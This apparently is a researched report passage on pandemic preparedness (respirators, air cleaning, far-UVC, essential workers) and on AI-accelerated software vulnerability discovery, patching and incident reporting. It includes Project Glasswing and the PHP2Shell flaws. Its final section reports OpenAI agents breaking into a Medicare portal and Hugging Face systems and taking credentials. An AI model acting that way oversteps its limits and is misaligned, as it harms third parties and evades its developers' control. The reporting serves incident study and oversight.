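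This arithmetic assumes that the measures are independent, and they may not be. Suppose half of all transmission happens at work and half at home, and two measures each remove 80% of the transmission at work. Each alone cuts total transmission by 40%, but together they bring *R* down only to 1.56 because neither reduces transmission at home. Further workplace measures could not push *R* below 1.5.

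Compliance matters just as much. A measure that would cut transmission by 80% if everybody followed it may cut it by only 40% if half of them do, and by less if the people who refuse spend much of their time together. The starting value of *R* matters too. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) puts it at about 2.8 for the original COVID-19 virus and between 3.5 and 6 for smallpox. If *R* starts at 6, three measures that each cut transmission by 40% leave it at 1.3, so a country would need a fourth to bring it below 1.

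### Respirators

An N95 is a disposable mask with a filter designed to catch at least 95% of very small particles, but in use, air leaks around the edges. Gopal and colleagues cite measurements in which N95s blocked 79% to 90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57% to 86% when worn loosely. Blocking a given share of particles does not necessarily prevent the same share of infections. By Esvelt's rough estimate, someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might encounter 10,000 infectious units of virus, so a mask that blocked 90% of them would still let through 1,000.

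He prefers a powered respirator, in which a battery-driven fan pushes filtered air into a mask or hood. By the same estimate, it would let through between one and six units. But the powered respirators on sale when Gopal and colleagues wrote were expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. They called for a new design that needs no fitting or training, leaves the face visible, and costs about $200 a year. Esvelt thinks such a design requires no fundamental advance, but governments can't stockpile it until someone manufactures it.

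The available alternative is the elastomeric respirator, a rubbery half-mask with replaceable filters. The National Academies report that it is already standard equipment in many industries. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) recommends these masks for workers facing a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza, because N95s would be insufficient. Gopal and colleagues are less confident, arguing that most users wouldn't get even a tenfold reduction in exposure without individual fit testing, which is impractical for tens of millions of people. They also report that over 90% of people who wear tightly sealed masks for long periods get headaches or skin reactions.

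The better choice depends on the disease. Nearly a tenfold reduction would be very useful against something like COVID-19, and a government could buy the masks now, but workers might reasonably refuse to rely on them against a far deadlier virus.

Protecting workers for months takes far fewer reusable masks than disposable ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* cites about 50 million American essential workers and a national stockpile of about 540 million disposable N95s in 2022. At one mask per worker per day, the stockpile would last just over ten days. Covering 100 days would take five billion N95s, or 50 million reusable respirators with spare filters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended that the US government stockpile enough reusable respirators for essential workers.

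Shortages also influence official advice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American health authorities didn't recommend N95s outside healthcare because they wanted to save them for healthcare workers. According to *Estimated N95 Respirator Needs for Nonhealthcare Essential Workers in the United States*, by Fechter-Leggett, Fedan and colleagues, the authorities changed this advice only in May 2021.

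### Ventilation and filtration

Cleaner air protects people who don't wear masks. Engineers measure it in air changes per hour:

*air changes per hour = clean air delivered per hour / volume of the room*

Aircraft cabins get more than 20 air changes per hour, but Esvelt warns that bringing buildings to that level would be expensive and often noisy. Portable air purifiers are cheaper. They draw air through a HEPA filter, which removes nearly all fine particles, and they perform very well in test chambers.

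Air purifiers did much less in English care homes. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 91 homes either to receive purifiers for communal rooms and some bedrooms or to continue as usual. Over one winter, residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections in the homes given purifiers and 1.04 in the others. The adjusted rate was 8% lower with purifiers, but the 95% range ran from a 36% reduction to a 33% increase.

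The purifiers may have been too weak. Those in bedrooms delivered 60 cubic metres of clean air an hour, which would be 1.7 air changes an hour in a 36-cubic-metre bedroom. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. Two air-quality specialists, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech, separately estimated that the trial's rooms got between one and two, according to CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* The researchers had chosen low settings because they expected residents to find them more acceptable, according to *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*.

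The critics also doubt that the machines were always on. Hay and colleagues reported very high compliance, with 96% of residents having a filter in use on at least 20% of checks. Allen considers that threshold very low. One resident kept switching off the nearest purifier because he disliked using the electricity. Hay defends the trial as a realistic estimate of what happens when busy care homes have to look after the equipment. His results are good evidence against relying on quiet portable machines to reduce infections, but weak evidence about a building where a system nobody can switch off provides five or more air changes an hour.

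Scimex's *HEPA-14 air filters may not slow the spread of infections* reports that a smaller Australian trial also had disappointing results. Researchers in three care homes swapped purifiers with and without a high-grade filter after three months and found no clear difference in infections. Residents who stayed for the whole study had fewer infections, which is worth following up, though people who complete a trial may differ in health from those who leave.

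### Germicidal and far-ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light can kill airborne viruses and bacteria without forcing all the air through a filter. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so engineers aim them above people's heads or enclose them in an appliance that treats the air inside it.

Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested such appliances in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. They switched the appliances on and off in matched zones over 110 weeks, and counted 227 infections with the light on and 248 with it off. The infection rate was 9% lower with the light on, with a 95% range from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase. A later analysis of the cumulative trend found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2% in weekly infections. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026)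 emphasise this more favourable result in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*. The 9% estimate deserves more weight, because the researchers had planned that analysis before they saw the data.

A 9% cut in transmission would lower *R* from 3 to 2.73 and lengthen the doubling time in the worked example by about eight hours. A care-home trial can't directly measure the effect on a pandemic, because visitors and staff keep bringing in infections, but its results are far below the 40% in the example.

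Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a wavelength of roughly 200 to 235 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it barely gets past the outermost layer of skin or the surface of the eye. Lamps can therefore shine into an occupied room and disinfect the air between people. Esvelt considers it one of the best potential defences against a pandemic, but he acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had tested whether it reduces transmission among people.

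The first results from care homes are hard to interpret. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten Danish homes without lamps, one with lamps in its common rooms, and one with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the home with fewer lamps and 31% lower in the home with more, though the second result was compatible with no effect.

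More light should not have reduced the benefit. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and with one home in each group, they couldn't separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. The home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The infections included urinary tract infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. One listed affiliation is UV Medico, which made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

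Such a trial is under way. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues) describes the plan to test far-UVC in long-term care homes. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes another randomised trial, of germicidal ultraviolet devices in nursing homes.

Safety limits restrict the brightest uses. The Danish lamps had to comply with a daily limit of 23 millijoules per square centimetre. Esvelt suggests using one millijoule per square centimetre every second to clean the air between two people as they talk. Eight hours at that rate would deliver about 1,250 times the Danish limit. Sensors could switch the light on only during speech, but a person who talks for 6,400 seconds a day could still receive nearly 280 times the limit. Esvelt argues that far higher doses may prove safe and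 wants more studies before regulators raise the limits. Researchers also need to check how much ozone the lamps produce in occupied rooms.

The other obstacle is cost, which Esvelt put at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres at 2022 prices. If each worker occupies ten square metres, that is $1,000 to $2,000 per worker a year. He estimates that common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker a year, so lamps at those prices would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. He expects efficient LEDs to lower the price, but in 2022 their efficiency still had to improve at least fiftyfold.

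### Testing and isolation

Isolating people with symptoms requires no knowledge of the pathogen, but finding infected people without symptoms usually requires a test made for it. A rough estimate of the benefit is

*transmission prevented = share of cases found × share of their transmission still to come × share that isolation stops*

If tests find 80% of cases when 60% of their transmission is still to come, and isolation stops 80% of that remaining transmission, the programme prevents 38% of all transmission. If slower results leave only 30% still to come, the programme prevents 19%.

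Esvelt believes that testing everyone daily could in principle control most pandemics, if the test detects infection before people are most contagious and most infected people then isolate. Tracing the contacts of known cases takes fewer tests, but he expects even the best tracing systems to fail against a virus like influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it. He also proposes a phone app that would warn users when an infection came within a few social connections of them, so they could take precautions before meeting an infected person.

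Everything in such a system except the test itself can be ready before an outbreak. The response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak also lacked a test at first.

### Who has to keep working

People can stay at home only if others keep delivering food, water and power. Gopal and colleagues describe a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which a virus is so deadly and contagious that essential workers die or refuse to come to work. Households then run short of supplies and people go out to look for them, which spreads the virus and disrupts services further. Fear alone could start this process, even while infections are falling.

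Losing a few specialists can be enough to disrupt an essential service. Suppose a water plant has ten qualified operators and needs at least six on a given day. If each has a 10% chance of being absent, the plant will be short-staffed on about one day in 600. If the chance of absence rises to 30%, it will be short-staffed on 15% of days, and at 50%, on 62% of days. The real risk could be higher, because colleagues who share a control room may fall ill together.

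Gopal and colleagues would give protective equipment first to workers in food, water, power and law enforcement, and to the people making more equipment. Workers who produce spare parts and maintain machinery would come next, because these services would fail within weeks or months without them. If supplies were short, healthcare workers would come after all of these groups. Gopal and colleagues reason that most people would survive without healthcare, though many patients would die, whereas a population would not survive without food or water. A government would find this order hard to defend in public, and power workers might be less willing to take risks if they knew that no hospital would treat them.

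Esvelt estimated the size of these groups in the United States, though he divided them somewhat differently. The table applies his percentages to a population of 340 million. It also uses the 540 million N95s in the 2022 stockpile and his upper estimate of $300 per person for stockpiling and delivering better equipment.

| Workers to protect | Share of population | Number | Days of N95s, at one a day | Cost of better equipment |
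|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, water, energy, distribution, police and national guard | 4.6% | 16 million | 35 | $4.7 billion |
| The same, plus healthcare and critical manufacturing | 10.2% | 35 million | 16 | $10.4 billion |
| All official categories of essential worker | 16.5% | 56 million | 10 | $16.8 billion |

How narrowly a government defines essential work therefore matters almost as much as how much protective equipment it buys, because a narrower definition leaves fewer workers to protect. Separating workers from one another can further reduce the number who need respirators. Someone who repairs cables alone may not need one, and staff can run some equipment remotely. Esvelt also recommends stockpiling parts that a country normally imports.

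Exercises have exposed weaknesses in such plans, though governments have not always acted on the findings. In 2016, the UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that its plans and capacity were insufficient for a severe one. An American exercise in 2019, Crimson Contagion, revealed confusion over which federal agency was in charge and how the country would obtain enough protective equipment. Both problems recurred in 2020. Such exercises test officials' decisions but can't show how many power workers would come to work during a pandemic that was killing their colleagues. Gopal and colleagues list this among the main unanswered questions.

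### How preparations decay

Masks bought in one crisis may expire before the next. The Federation of American Scientists reported that many American states had begun discarding equipment they bought in 2020, as the case for paying to store it became less obvious. Gopal and colleagues recommend that managers rotate the stockpile by selling the oldest items to ordinary users before the items expire and buying replacements. Rotation also tests whether the distribution system works.

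Rotating a stockpile means selling masks before they expire, which requires enough buyers. If masks last five years, a stockpile of 540 million has to sell 108 million a year. That is more than the US stockpile distributed during the 2009 influenza pandemic, which was just over 85 million N95s, according to the National Academies. A 100-day supply of five billion would require sales of a billion a year, which makes a large stock of disposable masks very difficult to maintain.

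Skills and records go out of date too. If 15% of essential workers change jobs each year, more than half of the people on a delivery list will have left after five years, taking any training with them. The Center for Health Security recommends using reusable respirators routinely in healthcare and elsewhere, which would keep some workers familiar with them. It also recommends that government and private buyers place steady orders, so that manufacturers have a reason to stay in the business between emergencies.

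Equipment can lose its approval while it is still usable. In March 2026, an American regulator withdrew its approval of one reusable N95 half-mask at the manufacturer's request, according to AIHA's *NIOSH Grants Request from Reusable Respirators to Rescind One Approval* (2026). Nobody may now use or sell that model as an approved respirator, so anyone with a stockpile of it would have to replace it.

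## Finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them

Water plants, hospitals and banks depend on software, and one flaw in a widely used program can expose thousands of them to attack on the same day. Once somebody has written a repair, it is easy to copy, but getting everyone to install it is much harder.

### The patching cycle and the exposure period

The defensive cycle begins when someone finds a software flaw and reports it privately to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a repair, called a patch, test that it closes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release it. Every organisation that runs the program then has to install the patch. Meanwhile, security staff watch for intruders who got in before it was installed. If they find any, they clean the affected machines and restore lost data from backup.

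Reporting a flaw privately gives maintainers time to fix it before the details become public. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are volunteers. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) includes a template reply they can use to explain to the finder that they work on the project in their spare time.

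The exposure period is the time during which attackers can use a flaw against an organisation that has not yet installed the patch:

*exposure period = date of installation − date attackers can first use the flaw*

Suppose a developer starts looking for a flaw on day 0, attackers learn of it by studying the patch, and a company takes 60 days to install patches. In the first two rows of the table, attackers need two weeks to work out an attack.

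| Case | Patch released | Attackers can use the flaw | Company installs the patch | Exposure period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow discovery, slow installation | Day 30 | Day 44 | Day 90 | 46 days |
| Fast discovery, slow installation | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 61 | 46 days |
| The same, but attackers need only one day | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 61 | 59 days |
| The same, but the company installs within a week | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 8 | 6 days |

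Finding the flaw 29 days sooner makes every later date earlier too, so the company is exposed for just as long. But faster discovery helps when attackers would otherwise find the flaw themselves. If attackers had found it on day 20, the company in the first row would have been exposed for 70 days.

AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw independently. When the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If ten honest people have already found a flaw, attackers may have found it too, and keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it once did. Anand wants shorter deadlines, though these only protect users if maintainers can meet them. Anthropic plans to cut its own deadline to 30 days for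 serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The American defence research agency DARPA ran an early test of whether AI could speed up the first half of the cycle. Its AI Cyber Challenge lasted two years and ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code so they could score the results.

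In the final, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for these.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be patching a flaw, proving that one existed, or assessing someone else's bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total spending on computing and language models as $359,000. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched, which is more than the cost per task partly because several teams worked on the same flaws. It is still cheap compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies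 sometimes pay outsiders for reporting a single flaw.

The systems handled planted flaws about equally well in Java and C, but they produced 11 patches for real flaws in Java and none for the six real flaws in C. Planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to how well such systems repair real ones. The competition also didn't test whether anyone would accept or install the patches once the systems had submitted them.

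DARPA then offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project to work with the maintainers of important software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding software flaws than its predecessors. It did not release the model to the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave trusted early access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, so that they could find and repair flaws during the adaptation window, before attackers used them.

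Within a month, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had reported 22 Firefox flaws from two weeks of work with an earlier Claude model.

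CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone became.

The evidence is better for open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to each flaw. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for reports and patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

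| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some reports are wrong or concern trivial problems, so the real backlog is smaller.

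Finding flaws was no longer the slowest step. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six candidates, and Anthropic had not yet reported many of the flaws they confirmed. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic said then that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and an average based on finished patches leaves out the flaws that take longest.

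Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff and didn't have to persuade anyone outside the company to accept their fixes.

### What the counts leave out

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been Glasswing's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, a number that Poireault (2026) circulated widely in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's total for the same day was 629. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only after its disclosure period has closed. But Garrity also found that Anthropic's lists were inconsistent,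 and outsiders can't check the higher figure. The security specialist Bruce Schneier had complained about this secrecy after the May update, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. By either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives more damaging evidence about the quality of the findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Eighteen flaws had already been fixed by the time Anthropic reported them. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates.

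In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a faster, opt-in service that sends them reports no person has reviewed (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The reports no longer wait for human review before they are sent, but maintainers have more checking to do. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity, and had yet to judge the other nine.

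Garrity also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he attributes to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence, because if a defensive programme worked perfectly, attackers would never use the flaws it found. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, so it benefits when customers conclude that a raw count of flaws is a poor guide.

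### The PHP flaws

OpenAI's trusted access for defenders faced its hardest test in October. The company's Patch the Planet initiative supplies its leading models to security companies that look for flaws in open-source software. One of them, Calif, found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the same flaws separately with other models. The flaws, which journalists and security specialists named PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a web server.

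An outside audit had drawn attention to one of the PHP flaws in 2024, so AI's main contribution was to show that it was urgent. According to the PHP Foundation, the security team worked by consensus, and every proposed repair risked breaking existing websites or add-ons. The work kept stalling because nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time (UA.News, *PHP Foundation has one full-time employee*).

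The foundation announced on 20 October that a critical patch would follow the next day, so that website owners could prepare. The details leaked within hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*, someone accidentally released a video of the flaw, and others used AI to work out the rest. The software company Chainguard then gave its customers the fix about six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the evidence doesn't support those reports. An early patch protects the company's customers but puts everyone else at greater risk.

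The exposure period may have started earlier for some servers. Decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. The foundation's director said that week that she had no evidence of attacks before disclosure.

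Government cyber agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and America's National Security Agency, advised owners who couldn't patch their websites to take them offline. Hundreds did, including London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services, some Japanese banks and Australia's cyber agency, which shut the website that carried its guidance.

#### How fast owners installed the patch

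The security company Censys scanned the internet to track who had updated. Owners patched about 4.3 million PHP services on each of the first two full days, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). By 26 October, the pace had fallen to about 346,000 a day. By 30 October, nine days after the patch, 12.4 million services had moved to a safe version and 29.6 million had not (Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026)), which means about 30% of the known vulnerable services had been patched.

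Many owners had no ordinary update to install. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* breaks down the 43 million or so services that disclosed their version around 26 October:

| State of the service | Number |
|---|---|
| Already safe | 11 million |
| Vulnerable, with a finished update available | 8.8 million |
| On PHP 8.1 or older, with no official release | About 24 million |

The foundation published repairs for three of the older versions, but owners had to build them into the software themselves. Some Linux distributors supplied ready-made fixes without changing the version number, so the scans probably overstate the number of services still vulnerable. Even so, fewer than half the services on two of the four supported versions had been updated. More than half of all PHP services hide their version, and nobody knows how many of those are safe.

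#### How much damage followed

Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but as of 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later confirmed that attackers were using the flaws and gave federal agencies until 29 October to protect themselves. Three weeks after the patch, still only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, mostly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet (ITPro, *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*). Entrevue reports one larger case, in which hackers linked to China took control of 25 servers in four countries.

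Going offline for a few days to avoid a possible takeover was reasonable, because officials had to decide before they knew how difficult the attack would be. Some specialists nonetheless concluded that the authorities had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins is poor evidence that the defence was fast enough. Tens of millions of services were apparently unpatched, so quick patching can't explain why there were so few. More likely, attackers had to adapt each attack to the server they were targeting, and the next flaw may be easier to use.

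### The rest of "Black October"

The PHP flaws were the most alarming of several problems that month, which some security specialists called "Black October". Someone also showed that an Indian company, eMudhra, had created eight secret keys that were very easy to guess. The keys should have been 116 digits long, but one was the number 4. Anyone who guessed them could have impersonated secure websites. Chrome blocked the affected certificates within two hours and Firefox within three, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Browser makers can block certificates this quickly because they control a list that every copy of the browser checks. Many other programs needed an update or a manual repair. GitLab and Oracle released patches for severe flaws in the same week.

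Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update. The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the normal load. Microsoft attributes the increase to searching for flaws with language models. Attackers had begun using only one of the October flaws before the update.

The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* cautions that finding a flaw does not mean anyone has attacked it. But there were also real attacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* cites a Reuters report that one criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and a Microsoft announcement about a hacker whose AI tool targeted hundreds of organisations. Neither case involved the PHP flaws. Better patching might not have stopped these attacks, since attackers can also get in with stolen passwords.

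### The cost of hurrying

A patch changes software that other programs rely on, so it can itself cause failures. In November, a series of outages disrupted travel, office work and access to bank accounts. Security experts and American officials told CNA that rushed patching was probably a major factor, although the causes were still unclear (*Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages*, 2026). Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, said companies were installing emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing.

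Whether a company should test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is during testing. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs £50,000, and three days of testing would lower that chance to 0.5%. Testing then saves £750 on average. If the risk of a £1 million break-in is one in 10,000 each day, waiting three days costs £300 on average, so the company should test. If attackers have begun scanning for the flaw and the daily risk rises to one in 1,000, waiting costs £3,000 on average, so the company should install the patch immediately.

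Of the about 100,000 flaws added to the public catalogue in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%, according to VulnCheck's Josh Bressers. A company could therefore rush a small number of patches and give the rest normal testing, but it is hard to choose which ones to rush. Past attacks are also becoming a less reliable guide, because AI makes it easier for attackers to use flaws they would once have ignored.

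### Protection that doesn't wait for a patch

Reducing the code that a stranger can reach defends even against flaws that nobody has found. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes an example in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. Its maintainers, working with Anthropic, moved some security checks earlier, which reduced the code reachable before login by about a fifth. The first attempt at the change left two gaps, which Claude found and the maintainers closed.

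Organisations can take similar steps with software they didn't write. A firewall's management page rarely needs to be open to the whole internet, and closing it would have blocked the main route into the systems that attackers breached through PHP. Anthropic advises network defenders to require a second proof of identity at login and to keep detailed logs, which help staff notice a break-in and work out what the intruder accessed.

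Backups limit the damage when other defences fail. How much an organisation loses depends on how old its last clean copy is and how long it takes to restore. A hospital that copies its records every night and keeps each copy for 14 days loses at most a day of records if a disk fails. But if an intruder has been altering its systems unnoticed for 20 days, every remaining copy may contain the intruder's changes. The hospital therefore needs some older copies, and at least one that is disconnected from its network so that an intruder can't delete it.

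Restoring systems takes time too. If the hospital has 40 systems and its staff can rebuild four a day, full recovery takes ten days, so the order matters a great deal to patients. A rehearsal would show whether the backups work and which systems depend on others. Staff have to patch the restored machines before reconnecting them, or the intruder can return by the same route. The backups also help when a hurried patch goes wrong, since staff can go back to the version that worked.

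### Who got early access and whether it was enough

Anthropic's first partners in Project Glasswing were mostly large organisations whose software many others use. This was a sensible place to start, because fixing a flaw in a browser protects everyone who installs the update. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement, reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. The expansion still left out most countries and nearly all hospitals.

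In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a wider scheme for security professionals and divided access into three tiers. Critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and established researchers can apply for the first, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for the second, which adds authorised simulated attacks to test systems. The third has the fewest restrictions and covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The US government helps vet its members, which may make it hard for some foreign operators to join.

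Access to a model would not have solved the main problem for many of those left out. A small firm that rents space on a shared web server can't patch PHP on its own and had to wait for its hosting company. If a clinic in a poor country runs an unsupported version of PHP, it needs someone to move its website to a newer one. Volunteer maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. Proposed code changes to PHP nearly doubled in a year, while the number of contributors did not.

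An adaptation window of four to seven months from Glasswing's launch would have closed between early August and early November. By then, maintainers had patched 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Defenders did not finish within the usual lag, but they may have had more time than the average suggests, because there is no clear evidence that any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by that date. Organisations that could repair and update their own products, such as Mozilla, made the best use of the time.

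Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Its November figures on open-source software don't yet show much of a shift. They also don't cover what happens after a patch is released, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

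## Reporting AI incidents and organising the response

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, helps someone cause it, or nearly does either. Some parts of the response depend on knowing that AI was involved. The developer may need to stop a model, other possible victims may need to check their systems, and lawmakers need to learn which harms are becoming common. Other parts do not, such as repairing a software flaw, which a maintainer can do without knowing whether an AI model found it.

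### Who notices an AI incident

The developer of a closed model can best see what the model did, because it runs the model and can keep records. But it may not look at the right record for months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out only through a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Developers publish threat reports about misuse they have caught on their own services, but they choose which cases to describe. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they do with it.

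Victims of AI-enabled harm often can't identify its source, and may not notice the harm at all. Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, caught an intruder in its systems in July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company concluded an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, and went to the police without knowing whose agent it was. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, began investigating its portal only after OpenAI wrote to it.

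Public databases collect incidents that others have disclosed. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face breach as incident 1604, with 12 reports attached. Researchers can use such a database to look for patterns, but a rise in entries may reflect more press coverage rather than more incidents. It also can't include a breach that neither the developer nor the victim discloses. Bengio and colleagues want companies and governments to share reports of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, which would fill part of this gap.

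Employees sometimes know about incidents that their company has not disclosed. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects some of these employees from retaliation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, so an employee worried about a smaller incident may have to rely on other laws. SB 53 does not protect outside specialists hired to test a company's models from retaliation, although they may be the first to see a problem.

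Independent investigators can check a company's account, but only as far as the company lets them. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face breach, and they published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates excluded OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings and most of its response.

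### Why AI's part is hard to establish

Investigators first have to find out whether someone used an AI model, and whose it was. In the Hugging Face case, this required evidence from both companies. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked it whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its own agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

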